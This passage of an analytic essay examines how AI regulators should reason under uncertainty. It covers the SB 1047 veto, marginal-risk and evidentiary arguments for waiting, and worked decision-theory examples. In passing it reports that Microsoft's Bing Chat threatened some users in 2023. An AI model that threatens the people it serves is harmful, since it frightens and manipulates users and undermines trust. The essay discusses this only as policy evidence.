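Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He did not defend waiting for proof. He objected mainly that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, while exempting small, specialised models that could be equally or more dangerous.

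That complaint is admissible on every reading of the norm, but on its own it supports writing a better bill rather than having none. To justify a veto, Newsom also had to argue that a badly aimed law is worse than no law for the time being. He did so by warning that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Bengio and colleagues later raised the same worry about entrenchment. The worry is reasonable, though Newsom gave no evidence that the effect would be large.

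Newsom also insisted that any Californian framework "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Whether the norm rules this out depends on what he meant by evidence. If only observed harm counts, a law on catastrophic risk has to wait for a catastrophe. The norm rules out waiting for that, and Newsom had just rejected it himself. If evidence includes forecasts and experiments, he was only asking for better analysis. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as observed harms. Newsom's request for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities suggests that he took a similarly broad view.

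Senator Scott Wiener's office called the veto message contradictory for finding that the bill went both too far and not far enough, and that the risks were urgent but called for caution. The first two findings are compatible, just as one speed limit can be too low for motorways and too high outside schools. Wiener also rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical support. Lofgren, by contrast, praised the veto and wanted any framework to rest on "empirical data" and be "fit for purpose" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill*, 2024). Fitness for purpose is the stronger ground, because it does not depend on how much evidence of danger there is.

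### Marginal risk first

In December 2024 Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made the most direct case for waiting. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argued that the US should depart from its existing rules only once it understands the marginal risks of AI, which are the risks AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible. One example is how much more a would-be poisoner can learn from a chatbot than from a search engine. He argued that the discussion so far consisted of "research questions and hypotheticals", so by his argument the US should not make new rules yet.

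The norm bars this argument on every reading, because the words "only once" make a lack of understanding enough to justify delay, however bad the harm might be and however cheap the measure. The concept of marginal risk is fine, since a regulator can estimate that risk roughly and revise the estimate later.

Casado's piece also contains arguments that the norm allows. He pointed out that some technology policies, such as building back doors into encryption, have failed whenever governments tried them and may even have weakened security. That is a reason to avoid similar policies, but a duty to report test results is not much like a back door. He also noted that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". Here he was offering evidence of safety rather than citing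 a lack of proof, and the evidence is fairly good for the models he had in mind. It is weaker for their successors, and within about a year criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were using AI in their operations.

A more defensible version appears in a16z's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, which says that existing criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law should apply when people use AI to break the law. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a coalition of the bill's opponents, similarly objected that SB 1047 regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. If existing law deters misuse well enough, a government can justify waiting without appealing to ignorance. But such law mostly applies after the damage is done, which helps little when the damage is irreversible or the culprit could never pay for it.

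### A high standard for committal policy

Five days before the veto, seventeen academics published a more careful position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They held that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They reasoned that major legislation may do more harm than good when lawmakers do not clearly understand the risks. Since current understanding was quite limited, highly committal policy should wait.

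They argued for waiting on heavy restrictions and for something close to monitoring in the meantime. They recommended more transparency, suggested that a registry of capable models might help, and asked for early-warning systems that combine laboratory tests with reports of real incidents. They also proposed a blueprint setting out in advance which policy responses would follow from possible findings, such as a specific dangerous capability.

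The sole-ground reading allows an argument based on the harm that mistaken laws do. Under the no-weight reading, the argument must also explain why evidence of a harm should have to meet a high standard when a regulator may already discount that harm by its probability. The missing premise is that highly committal rules are hard to undo, which makes it valuable to keep the option of not having them.

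Suppose a licensing law would cost $30 billion over its life. It would prevent $100 billion of harm if frontier models are dangerous and none if they are not, and the probability that they are dangerous is 0.4. Passing the law now has an expected net value of 0.4 × 100 − 30, or $10 billion. Suppose also that evidence will settle the question in a year, and that a year's delay would let $10 billion of the harm happen if the models are dangerous. If the legislature waits and passes the law only if the models turn out to be dangerous, the expected net value is 0.4 × (90 − 30), or $24 billion. Waiting is better, even though the law is cost-effective now and nobody has used the lack of proof as an extra reason against it.

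The result depends on the law being permanent and on a year's delay doing little harm. If the legislature could repeal the law after a year, when it had cost only $5 billion, passing it now would be worth 0.4 × 70 − 0.6 × 5, or $25 billion, slightly more than waiting. If the delay allowed $50 billion of harm instead of $10 billion, waiting would be worth $8 billion, less than the $10 billion from passing the permanent law now.

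This argument depends on uncertainty, since waiting would be pointless if the answer were already known. The strictest version of the no-weight reading therefore rules it out, because that version forbids uncertainty from making any difference. The sensible version allows the argument, since the 0.4 enters the calculation only once.

The academics also never said what would meet their standard. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, called the milestones at the end of the proposal "unworkably vague" and argued that existing work had arguably met several of them already. Soon after the veto, the newsletter Transformer suggested that people who want evidence-based regulation should name the concrete findings that would trigger action. This is a useful way to test whether an official arguing for delay is waiting for particular evidence, since an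 unspecified standard can justify waiting forever.

Rishi Bommasani, the first author, later put more emphasis on producing evidence. In a 2025 Stanford HAI interview, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, he said policy should speed up the generation of evidence so that a lack of it does not paralyse governments. He acknowledged that people had used the desire for evidence to obstruct governance.

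### Probabilities that nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton object to the forecasts themselves. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which Casper and colleagues quote, they call estimating such probabilities "not meaningful" because there is no past data to calibrate the predictions. They make their fullest argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology on the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

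They write that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways. One is to cite the frequency of similar past events, but nothing similar has happened. Another is to rely on a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, but there is no such theory of AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, but judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a record of good forecasting. The 75th percentile estimate in the first group was at least 100 times the 25th percentile estimate in the second.

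A track record also cannot show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they predict, but one never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster overstates rare dangers, perhaps by a factor of thousands. Yet detecting this with 95% confidence would take around a hundred million predictions under one common scoring method and around a trillion under another.

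To get from there to a policy of waiting, they rely on the premise that a government in a liberal democracy needs better grounds for restricting people than a disputed belief that others could reasonably reject. A restriction on the open release of models would rest on such a belief, so they conclude that governments should not impose it.

The no-weight reading bars this argument, because the premise about freedom only makes uncertainty decisive and gives no separate reason for delay. The sole-ground reading is easier to satisfy, because the essay also mentions that such restrictions are costly and that the costs fall unevenly. Someone convinced by the premise about freedom should probably reject the norm rather than try to comply with it, because the two differ on who should bear the burden of an unresolved question.

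Narayanan and Kapoor could instead deny that extinction is a plausible enough threat for the norm to apply, and they do compare it with alien invasion. But they cannot consistently argue that the danger is improbable, as the norm allows a sceptical official to do, because if no estimate is meaningful, a low one isn't either. They do give reasons to suspect that published estimates are too high, such as that people who expect AI to be enormously powerful are more likely to go into AI research. That doesn't show that a low estimate would be reliable. A reader of AI as Normal Technology commented that uncertainty "cuts both ways", so it also undermines the confident claim that restrictions would increase the risk. The reader accepted the recommendation to adopt policies that help "even if the risk is negligible". The norm allows that recommendation, but the recommendation favours inexpensive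 monitoring at least as much as waiting.

By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had joined Bommasani in a position that relies much less on missing evidence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast it alters society. They want institutional reform, evidence on whether AI will speed up its own development, and a broad set of defences centred on resilience. The premise about speed could support waiting on licensing, because it implies that there is more time before prevention fails. The norm allows this premise because evidence can support or undermine it. The premise is less reassuring about harms that require no organisation to change, such as an attack by one person with a downloaded model.

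### Arguments from missing proof of safety

Only the two-sided reading rules out the argument that the government should forbid a model's release because nobody has shown the model to be safe. The sole-ground and no-weight readings restrict only the reasons for postponing a measure, so even a bad argument for a licence or a halt cannot violate them.

Opponents of SB 1047 thought an early version relied on this kind of reasoning. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (June 2024) objected that developers would have to guarantee, even before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. If this description was correct, the draft shifted the burden of proof to developers and set a standard that none of them could meet. A supporter who defended that rule only by saying that the models were unproven would have violated the norm on its two-sided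 reading.

Arguments for a halt usually include more than an appeal to missing knowledge. An open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development because laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". The first two complaints are about missing knowledge, but the third can be a positive claim about a defect, like saying that a car has no brakes. If so, even the two-sided reading allows the argument, and the dispute is then about whether the claim is true.

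Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make a legal case for a duty to regulate AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They start from the premise that the probability of extinction from AI is uncertain but generally agreed not to be zero. They argue that because the harm would be so large, a lack of scientific certainty cannot justify inaction, so states are obliged to address the threat.

That last step does not follow from the norm, which removes one excuse for inaction and leaves a state free to offer others. Druzin and colleagues fill the gap with two legal premises, that precaution is a general principle of international law and that the right to life requires states to take active steps against threats to it. These premises give the conclusion much stronger support. The two-sided reading does not bar the argument either, because the size of the harm and the duty to protect life are reasons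 for action beyond the lack of proof of safety. It is still doubtful whether the duty extends to a threat whose probability nobody knows, since almost any threat that people can imagine has a probability that is "not zero". A duty to regulate also leaves the method open, so a state might fulfil it with a monitoring law.

Other arguments for licensing are better. Transformer quotes one from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI policy, about a future model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He would allow a company to deploy it only if a determined person would "reliably fail" to get such advice from it. The norm does not rule out this argument under any reading, because the argument relies on a positive finding about what the model can do. It is stronger still if the company wants to publish the weights, since nobody can take them back.

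### Two arguments for monitoring

Casper and colleagues offer two arguments for monitoring, and only the first depends on uncertainty. It holds that a need to understand the risks better is "a reason to pass regulation–not to delay it", provided that the regulation concerns how developers work and what they document. Its premises are that governments do not know enough about the risks and that registration, testing and incident reports would help them learn more. Even the two-sided reading of the norm allows this argument, because the second premise gives a reason beyond the lack of proof of safety. Without that premise, the argument would rest only on the lack of proof.

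The other argument is that some monitoring imposes very little burden. Many proposals apply only to models whose training exceeds a certain cost or amount of computation, and critics rightly call these crude measures of danger. A crude measure could do serious damage if crossing the threshold led to a ban, but if it only required companies to register, the worst outcome would be that some of them do paperwork that regulators did not intend for them. A light burden alone does not justify a requirement, but Casper and colleagues also name a benefit, which is that the government can see who is building frontier models.

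They consider the objection that light duties lead to heavy ones. They answer that this would happen only if the information companies reported persuaded legislators to go further, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. This answer seems too quick, because legislators can also extend a rule for bad reasons once the administrative system is in place. The objection is a prediction about politics, so the norm allows opponents of monitoring to use it under any reading.

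Anthropic (2024) made an ordinary cost-benefit argument for SB 1047 in a letter to Newsom on 21 August. The AI company had proposed amendments, many of which the legislature adopted, and it now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Reasoning under the norm can take this form, admitting doubt without treating it as decisive either way.

### The comparison with tobacco

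Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess who made three statements about an unnamed danger. A cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965 wanted no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Lofgren and her colleagues wrote in their letter to Newsom that "current evidence suggests otherwise". Fred Singer, in a 1990 paper against action on climate change, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues also describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" in which an industry funds doubtful science, advertises the controversy and asks for more research. Historians have also found this playbook in the debates over acid rain and the ozone layer.

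They also point to industry interests. Five of the seventeen academics who called for a high evidentiary standard had company ties that they did not disclose in their statement, including a vice-presidency at Meta and co-founder roles at several AI firms. A later note stated only that some authors had unlisted affiliations. Casado openly told an audience that as a venture capitalist he was clearly biased, and that he should have a voice but "should not drive the conversation" (Fortune, 2024).

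Similar wording does not make an argument bad. The doctor's statement was wrong because the evidence existed, and by 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The same sentence could be true of some other product. Casper and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from quotations out of context, and Lofgren's case shows why. Her letter of 7 August has almost the same sentence about current evidence, but it concerns restrictions on open models. She follows it with a report by a US government agency that had sought public comment, examined the risks, and recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them. She is therefore appealing to an inquiry that looked for a danger, which is very different from arguing that nobody has proved one.

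The comparison also relies on reasoning that would discredit both sides, since each has arguments that resemble past mistakes. In Casado's example of GPT-2, people warned of a danger that did not appear, and a critic could use that case to dismiss every later warning that sounds similar. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, repeats the tobacco comparison but concedes "limits to any analogy", since some leaders of AI companies draw attention to the risks of their own products. She adds that they may do so to gain influence over regulation.

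Tobacco companies had an interest in what researchers found, and AI companies now control much of the information about their models. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. When those who ask for proof of harm also control access to the evidence, a lack of proof is a weaker sign of safety, just as a clean result from a poor test is. The "no evidence of harm" argument is therefore weaker in AI than in a field with open data, whoever makes it. This does not affect Lofgren and Eshoo's point about models released in other states.

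### Why no option drops out

The norm excludes an option only if it bars every argument for that option. One admissible argument is enough to keep an option available, and each of the three has at least one that survives all the readings:

| Option | What the norm bars | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | "Nobody has proved that the models are dangerous" | The law would not stop people from releasing the same models elsewhere (Lofgren and Eshoo) |
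| Monitoring | "Nobody has proved that the models are safe", on the two-sided reading and only if reporting counts as a restriction | Reports would supply missing information at low cost (Casper and colleagues) |
| Licensing | "Nobody has proved that the models are safe", on the two-sided reading | Tests have found a dangerous capability, and nobody can recall a released model |

The norm leaves each option with at least one good argument, meaning one whose premises are plausible in at least some realistic cases. This is a fairer test than counting any argument at all, because people can invent an argument for anything, and then perhaps no rule about arguments could ever exclude an option. The arguments in the right-hand column pass the fairer test. Copies of a model do cross state borders, companies do hold information that governments lack, and a released model cannot be recalled. Waiting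 can also still be defended on the ground that leaving options open is valuable, except on the strictest version of the no-weight reading.

These arguments do not apply equally to every measure. Someone who wants to wait can oppose an expensive licensing law by citing its cost, its permanence and the poor state of the tests. Most of those reasons do not apply to a duty to publish safety information that a company already has. Without evidence that the duty would be costly, useless or hard to repeal, an opponent may have only the argument that nobody has proved the danger, which the norm rules out. Lofgren and Eshoo did not make that argument in their letter opposing SB 1047, where they called the bill's public reporting requirements "a positive change".

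## What must be added before the norm selects a policy?

Regulators who all obey the norm can choose different policies, even if they agree about what each policy would achieve. Suppose that a risk from frontier AI either is real or is not, and that a government expects these losses:

| Option | Loss if the risk is real | Loss if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 40 | 30 |
| Monitoring | 60 | 5 |
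| Waiting | 100 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative. Each is the cost of the policy plus the harm it fails to prevent. If the risk is real and nobody acts, the harm is 100. Licensing costs 30 whether or not the risk is real, and fails to prevent 10 of that harm. Monitoring costs 5 and fails to prevent 55.

### Three regulators and three policies

One regulator uses maximin and looks only at the worst loss under each option. The worst losses are 40 for licensing, 60 for monitoring and 100 for waiting, so she chooses licensing.

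Another wants to minimise her greatest regret. Regret is the difference between the loss she suffers and the smallest loss she could have had in the same situation. If the risk is real, licensing has the smallest loss, 40, so the regrets are 0 for licensing, 20 for monitoring and 60 for waiting. If it is not real, waiting has the smallest loss, 0, so the regrets are 30 for licensing, 5 for monitoring and 0 for waiting. Her greatest regret is therefore 30 for licensing, 20 for monitoring and 60 for waiting, and she chooses monitoring.

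A third regulator estimates the probability p that the risk is real and minimises the expected loss:

- Licensing: 40p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 10p
- Monitoring: 60p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 55p
- Waiting: 100p

Waiting beats monitoring if 100p is less than 5 + 55p, that is, if p is below 1/9. Monitoring beats licensing if 5 + 55p is less than 30 + 10p, that is, if p is below 5/9. So she waits if p is below 1/9, monitors if p is between 1/9 and 5/9, and licenses if p is above 5/9. If she puts p at 0.05, the expected losses are 5 for waiting, 7.75 for monitoring and 30.5 for licensing, so she waits.

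None of them uses an argument that the norm bars. The first two never mention probability or proof. The third waits because she thinks the danger is improbable, which the norm allows if her estimate rests on evidence and not merely on the absence of proof. The two-sided reading doesn't bar the case for licensing either, because that case rests on the size of the worst loss, not on a lack of proof of safety. Only the strictest version of the no-weight reading would constrain the choice, because it requires a regulator to treat the risk as certain, and licensing then has the smallest loss.

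### How fragile the choices are

Maximin doesn't account for how much a regulator gives up to improve the worst case. If waiting lost 41 instead of 100 when the risk was real, maximin would still select licensing, even though licensing would save only 1 if the risk was real and waste 30 if it was not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a similar choice excessively risk-averse.

Minimax regret does count forgone benefits, and the economists Chisholm and Clarke preferred it as a version of the precautionary principle partly for that reason. But the policy it selects depends on which options are listed, so whoever draws up the list can influence the result. Adding a ban on frontier models that loses 10 if the risk is real and 60 if it is not lowers the smallest loss when the risk is real to 10. The greatest regrets become 60 for the ban, 30 for licensing, 50 for monitoring and 90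 for waiting. The rule now selects licensing instead of monitoring, although the only change was to add an option that it rejects.

Maximin can also recommend doing nothing. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying, and officials could add iron acetate, which would harm the animals that drink there. Scientists disagree about whether the lake will recover on its own, survive only if treated, or die regardless. The worst outcome is to add the chemical and still lose the lake, so maximin recommends leaving the lake alone, while minimax regret recommends treating it. Hansson thought maximin gave the properly cautious answer.

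The same thing happens in the AI example if regulators admit that their policies might fail. Suppose that the risk is real but no national policy reduces it, perhaps because someone releases an equally dangerous model abroad. Licensing then loses 130, monitoring 105 and waiting 100. Adding this third possibility to the table makes maximin select waiting instead of licensing. Minimax regret still selects monitoring, because the greatest regrets remain 30, 20 and 60. When Lofgren and Eshoo objected that Californians could download models released elsewhere, they were in effect claiming that this third possibility is realistic. A regulator who relies on maximin must decide whether they are right without any help from the norm.

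### When is maximin reasonable?

Defenders of maximin usually restrict it to certain situations. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner did so in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), drawing on criteria from John Rawls. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises them, maximin is plausible if four conditions hold:

1. Nobody can know how likely the possible outcomes are, or such knowledge is extremely insecure.
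2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. He also thought the rule fits climate change, where the real dispute is over whether its conditions hold, including which outcomes count as unacceptable.

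The condition about likelihoods seems to be met for human extinction from AI. AI experts and experienced forecasters disagreed widely in the tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, and Druzin and colleagues treat the scientific debate as unsettled. The condition is less clearly met for cyberattacks, which happen often enough for investigators to count them.

The requirement that a threat be credible can conflict with the requirement that its likelihood be unknown, because evidence that makes a threat credible often also helps people estimate its probability. Cyberattacks are plainly realistic, but something is known about their likelihood. The likelihood of loss of control is unknown, but some experts deny that the threat is realistic. Biological weapons may come closest to meeting both requirements, because legal limits keep the evidence scarce, yet several developers have been unable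 to rule out the danger with their own tests.

The condition about unacceptable outcomes assumes that the policy maximin selects would avoid them. If licensing could end in the same catastrophe as waiting, licensing doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum, and the case for maximin fails.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. In the original table, licensing guarantees a loss of no more than 40, and a regulator who satisfies the condition hardly minds whether she loses 40 or nothing. Such indifference is hard to believe in the case of frontier AI, whose supporters expect it to speed up medical research and help defenders repair software. If a licensing law delayed an effective treatment, some people who could have lived would die, and a government cannot disregard their lives as a minor gain.

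The first of two replies is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them, which is how the economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition. This is plausible for extinction, though not for most cyberattacks. But if no gain can outweigh even a small chance of extinction, a government should give up almost anything to reduce that chance, and only the requirement of a credible threat stops the argument from applying to every imagined catastrophe.

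The other reply is that licensing mostly postpones the gains. If a treatment arrives two years late, the world still gets most of its value over the following century. I think this is the better reply, but it assumes that the delay is short and that regulators eventually approve safe models. A regulator who insists on proof that nobody can supply would postpone the gains indefinitely.

The answer also depends on what the licence restricts. The public loses very little if a licence only stops companies from offering expert help with biological weapons, so the condition is much easier to meet for a narrow licence like the one Karnofsky proposed than for a licence covering every frontier model. But a regulator whose tests show that a model can give such help may not need maximin, since comparing expected losses would probably also support the licence.

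*There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that caution has a single rule at its centre. It disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases, and describes a handful of precautionary practices from navigation that together match those intuitions better. It also argues that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. If that is right, a regulator who has decided to be cautious must still choose which kind of caution to practise.

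### Two reasons to dwell on the worst case

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two attitudes that can justify special attention to bad outcomes. Under ambiguity aversion, people who cannot assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Risk avoidance gives worse scenarios extra weight whether or not the probabilities are sharp.

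The original table shows how each works. Suppose a regulator can say only that p lies between 0.05 and 0.3. If she is averse to ambiguity, she uses 0.3. The expected losses are then 33 for licensing, 21.5 for monitoring and 30 for waiting, so she chooses monitoring, which has the lowest. If she cannot narrow the range at all, she uses 1 and chooses licensing, as she would under maximin.

Now suppose everyone agrees p is exactly 0.1. Waiting has a slightly lower expected loss than monitoring, 10 against 10.5. A risk-avoiding regulator who gives the bad scenario twice its normal weight calculates as if p were 0.2. The loss is then 16 for monitoring and 20 for waiting, so she monitors.

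Better evidence can settle a disagreement that comes from ambiguity aversion, because it narrows the range of plausible probabilities. But the regulators in the second example already agree about the probability, so better evidence cannot settle a disagreement like theirs, which comes from risk avoidance.

### Kaivanto's signal-detection model

Regulators usually have some evidence, but not proof. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) models how they should use that evidence. He compares the precautionary principle with the innovation principle, which European industry has promoted since 2013 and under which policymakers should fully assess how their proposals affect innovation. He argues that the weak versions of the two principles are compatible, because each draws attention to the consequences of a different mistake.

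A type I error is stopping a harmless innovation. A type II error is allowing a harmful one to spread. The model depends on the ratio of their expected costs, here called k:

k = [(1 − p) × cost of a type I error] / [p × cost of a type II error]

Each cost is the extra loss compared with the right decision. In the table, licensing when the risk is not real loses 30 instead of 0, so a type I error costs 30. Waiting when the risk is real loses 100 instead of 40, so a type II error costs 60. If p is 0.2, then k is (0.8 × 30) / (0.2 × 60), or 2.

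The evidence takes the form of a score. In the simplest version, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless innovations and on d for harmful ones. The number d measures how well current science can tell the two apart. The expected cost of mistakes is lowest if the regulator intervenes whenever the score is above

x* = (ln k)/d + d/2.

With k at 2 and d at 1, the cutoff is about 1.19. A regulator who uses it would restrict about 42% of harmful innovations and 12% of harmless ones.

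If one error is far worse than the other, the cutoff moves so far that almost no score could change the decision. Kaivanto calls the two extremes a red light, where the regulator intervenes at once, and a green light, where she permits the innovation at once. Between them is an amber range, where she should "wait and monitor" and base her decision on the evidence.

The boundaries depend on how small a chance of a surprising score the regulator will tolerate. Let ε be that chance, and let z be the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability ε. If ε is 1%, z is about 2.33. Under a cautious version of Kaivanto's conditions, the light is red if even harmless innovations would score above the cutoff at least 99% of the time, and green if harmful ones would do so at most 1% of the time. Putting the formula for x* into these conditions gives:

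- Red: k ≤ e<sup>−(zd + d²/2)</sup>
- Amber: k between the two limits
- Green: k ≥ e<sup>zd + d²/2</sup>

With ε at 1%, the limits are:

| How well science discriminates (d) | Red at or below | Green at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.0013 | 775 |

Better science widens the amber range, because the evidence is then worth waiting for. When science discriminates poorly, the range almost disappears, and a small difference in expected costs can decide the policy. This is a problem for people who cite the immaturity of AI risk science as a reason to wait. If the available tests cannot distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, waiting for their results achieves nothing. Waiting for better tests may still be worthwhile, but only if someone expects them to arrive. Kaivanto allows regulators to include the value of such future evidence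 in the costs.

He also uses the model to explain polarisation. People who do not trust scientists treat d as zero. Among them, those who think k is slightly above 1 want no restrictions, and those who think it is slightly below 1 want to stop AI innovation altogether.

The ratio differs from one measure to another. Comparing monitoring with waiting in the table gives a loss of 5 for monitoring unnecessarily and 40 for failing to monitor when the risk is real. With p at 0.2, k is (0.8 × 5) / (0.2 × 40), or 0.5. If d is only 0.1, the regulator should impose monitoring immediately but not licensing, for which k is 2. Kaivanto therefore holds that nobody can say whether precaution is warranted without naming the measure. He also counts any new hazard that the measure creates. When governments phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, some of the substitutes turned out to be toxic to laboratory animals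 or to contribute to global warming.

Kaivanto calls the precautionary principle a "patch" for a mismatch between science and policy. Scientists conventionally accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, whatever the consequences of a mistake. With d at 1, a test that follows this convention detects only about 26% of harmful innovations. If p were 0.5, so that k was 0.5, the best cutoff would detect 88% of them, but it would also restrict 58% of harmless ones. Kaivanto thinks the principle would be unnecessary if scientists and policymakers all reported and used probabilities instead.

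The model shows what a regulator has to estimate, but it doesn't supply the estimates. Kaivanto concedes that interest groups heavily contest the costs, the distributions of scores and the tolerance for surprise. His amber light also differs from the monitoring policy in the table. In the basic model, the evidence costs nothing and arrives before any harm, whereas a reporting law costs money and leaves companies free to release AI models in the meantime.

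### Why sandboxes suit foundation models poorly

Kaivanto's main practical application is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a new product under supervision, usually for about six months. Britain's financial regulator popularised the term in 2016, and by 2024 there were 142 active sandboxes worldwide. Because the trial is small and short, neither kind of mistake can have very serious consequences. This keeps k in the amber range while the regulator and the company learn what a full release would involve.

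The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2026. Shortly before the deadline, The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reported that critics doubted whether sandboxes would be effective.

Kaivanto thinks sandboxes can work for particular applications of AI, but not for foundation models, a term that largely overlaps with general-purpose AI. To calculate k, a regulator has to know what the product is for and how bad it would be to misjudge it. But a foundation model's uses are open-ended. Careless users or criminals may misuse it, or combine it with other tools in ways nobody tested. Many models can also run on a user's own computer and spread easily across borders. He concludes that if sandboxes can work for such models, the justification must come from a different theory.

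This conclusion also applies to licensing laws for foundation models. If nobody can identify the costs of mistakes about such a model, a regulator cannot calculate k for a licensing law any more than for a sandbox, so she gets no red, amber or green light. She could use rough limits instead of exact costs. If a few known misuses were bad enough, they might justify a red light whatever the other risks were. But she would also need an upper limit on the benefits she was giving up, and those are as open-ended as the harms.

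### Weaker evidence for measures that inform

The agricultural economist Alan Randall offers a scheme that needs less precise inputs. In *A role for precaution in an integrated risk management framework* (2012), he starts from almost the same dilemma as Bengio.

His scheme, in the general form quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls for a sufficiently potent remedy when there is sufficiently strong evidence of a sufficiently serious threat. The seriousness of a threat depends on both the size of the harm and its likelihood. Remedies include preventing the harm, repairing the damage and adapting to it.

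Randall wants remedies both to protect people and to produce more evidence about the threat and what works against it. Weaker evidence and a smaller threat can justify a remedy that is more likely to produce such evidence, even if people doubt that it works. A duty to test models and report the results could therefore be justified sooner than a ban from which regulators learned nothing.

Suppose reports help the government respond earlier, which cuts the loss from monitoring in the loss table from 60 to 50 if the risk is real. The expected loss from monitoring falls to 5 + 45p. Monitoring now beats waiting once p exceeds 1/11, instead of 1/9, and beats licensing until p reaches 5/7, instead of 5/9. A regulator can therefore justify monitoring on weaker evidence, but needs stronger evidence to replace it with licensing.

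Monitoring loses this advantage if the reports contain nothing useful or nobody acts on them. Licensing can share the advantage, since an authority that requires tests before release also collects information. Randall explains how threat, evidence and remedy should vary together, but not how much evidence is enough for a given threat and remedy. He wants regulators to weigh the principle against other moral, political and economic considerations rather than rely on it alone.

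### Which premises do the selecting?

A regulator who follows the norm must still judge how likely the outcomes are, how bad they would be, and how much extra weight to give the worst of them. Some rules don't require all three judgments. Maximin, for instance, needs no probabilities, but only because it reflects an extreme attitude to risk.

People openly dispute the probabilities in the AI case, but how much the dispute matters depends on the losses. On the original table, a regulator who minimises expected loss would wait whether she put p at 3%, like the median AI expert in the forecasting tournament, or at 0.38%, like the median experienced forecaster. Both are far below 1/9, the threshold between waiting and monitoring. If waiting would lose 1,000 instead of 100 when the risk is real, that threshold falls to 1/189, or about 0.53%. She would then monitor at 3% but still wait at 0.38%.

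The losses are in dispute too. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that losses from delay often multiply, so that acting late can lead to losses orders of magnitude larger than acting early, while losses from early intervention are often linear. On that view, 1,000 may be a better figure than 100 for the loss from waiting. The worry about entrenchment is a reason to doubt that losses from early intervention are linear, because the losses from a bad law can grow too. Others put more weight on the benefits that regulation would prevent. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that Kaivanto quotes, holds that "speculative concerns" should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI.

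Part of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether a licensing law would reduce the harm at all, and evidence could narrow that part. Another part is about values. Kaivanto points out that some people refuse to trade certain things for any amount of something else, which has the same effect as treating the loss of those things as infinite. If one regulator refuses to trade away human survival and another refuses to trade away the freedom to innovate, a better estimate of p will not make them agree.

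The attitude to risk is equally hard to settle with evidence. Druzin and colleagues would have governments act on a possible catastrophe even when its probability is unknown, while Narayanan and Kapoor would not. The two groups could accept the same forecasts and the same table of losses and still disagree about whether to require a licence.

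## Does uncertainty itself give regulators a reason to monitor?

Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of understanding is a reason to pass laws that produce information. If they are right, people who disagree about probabilities, losses and attitudes to risk could still agree to monitor first. This is the strongest case that the argumentative norm favours one option, because under the norm supporters of monitoring may appeal to uncertainty but opponents may not.

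### Process and substantive regulation

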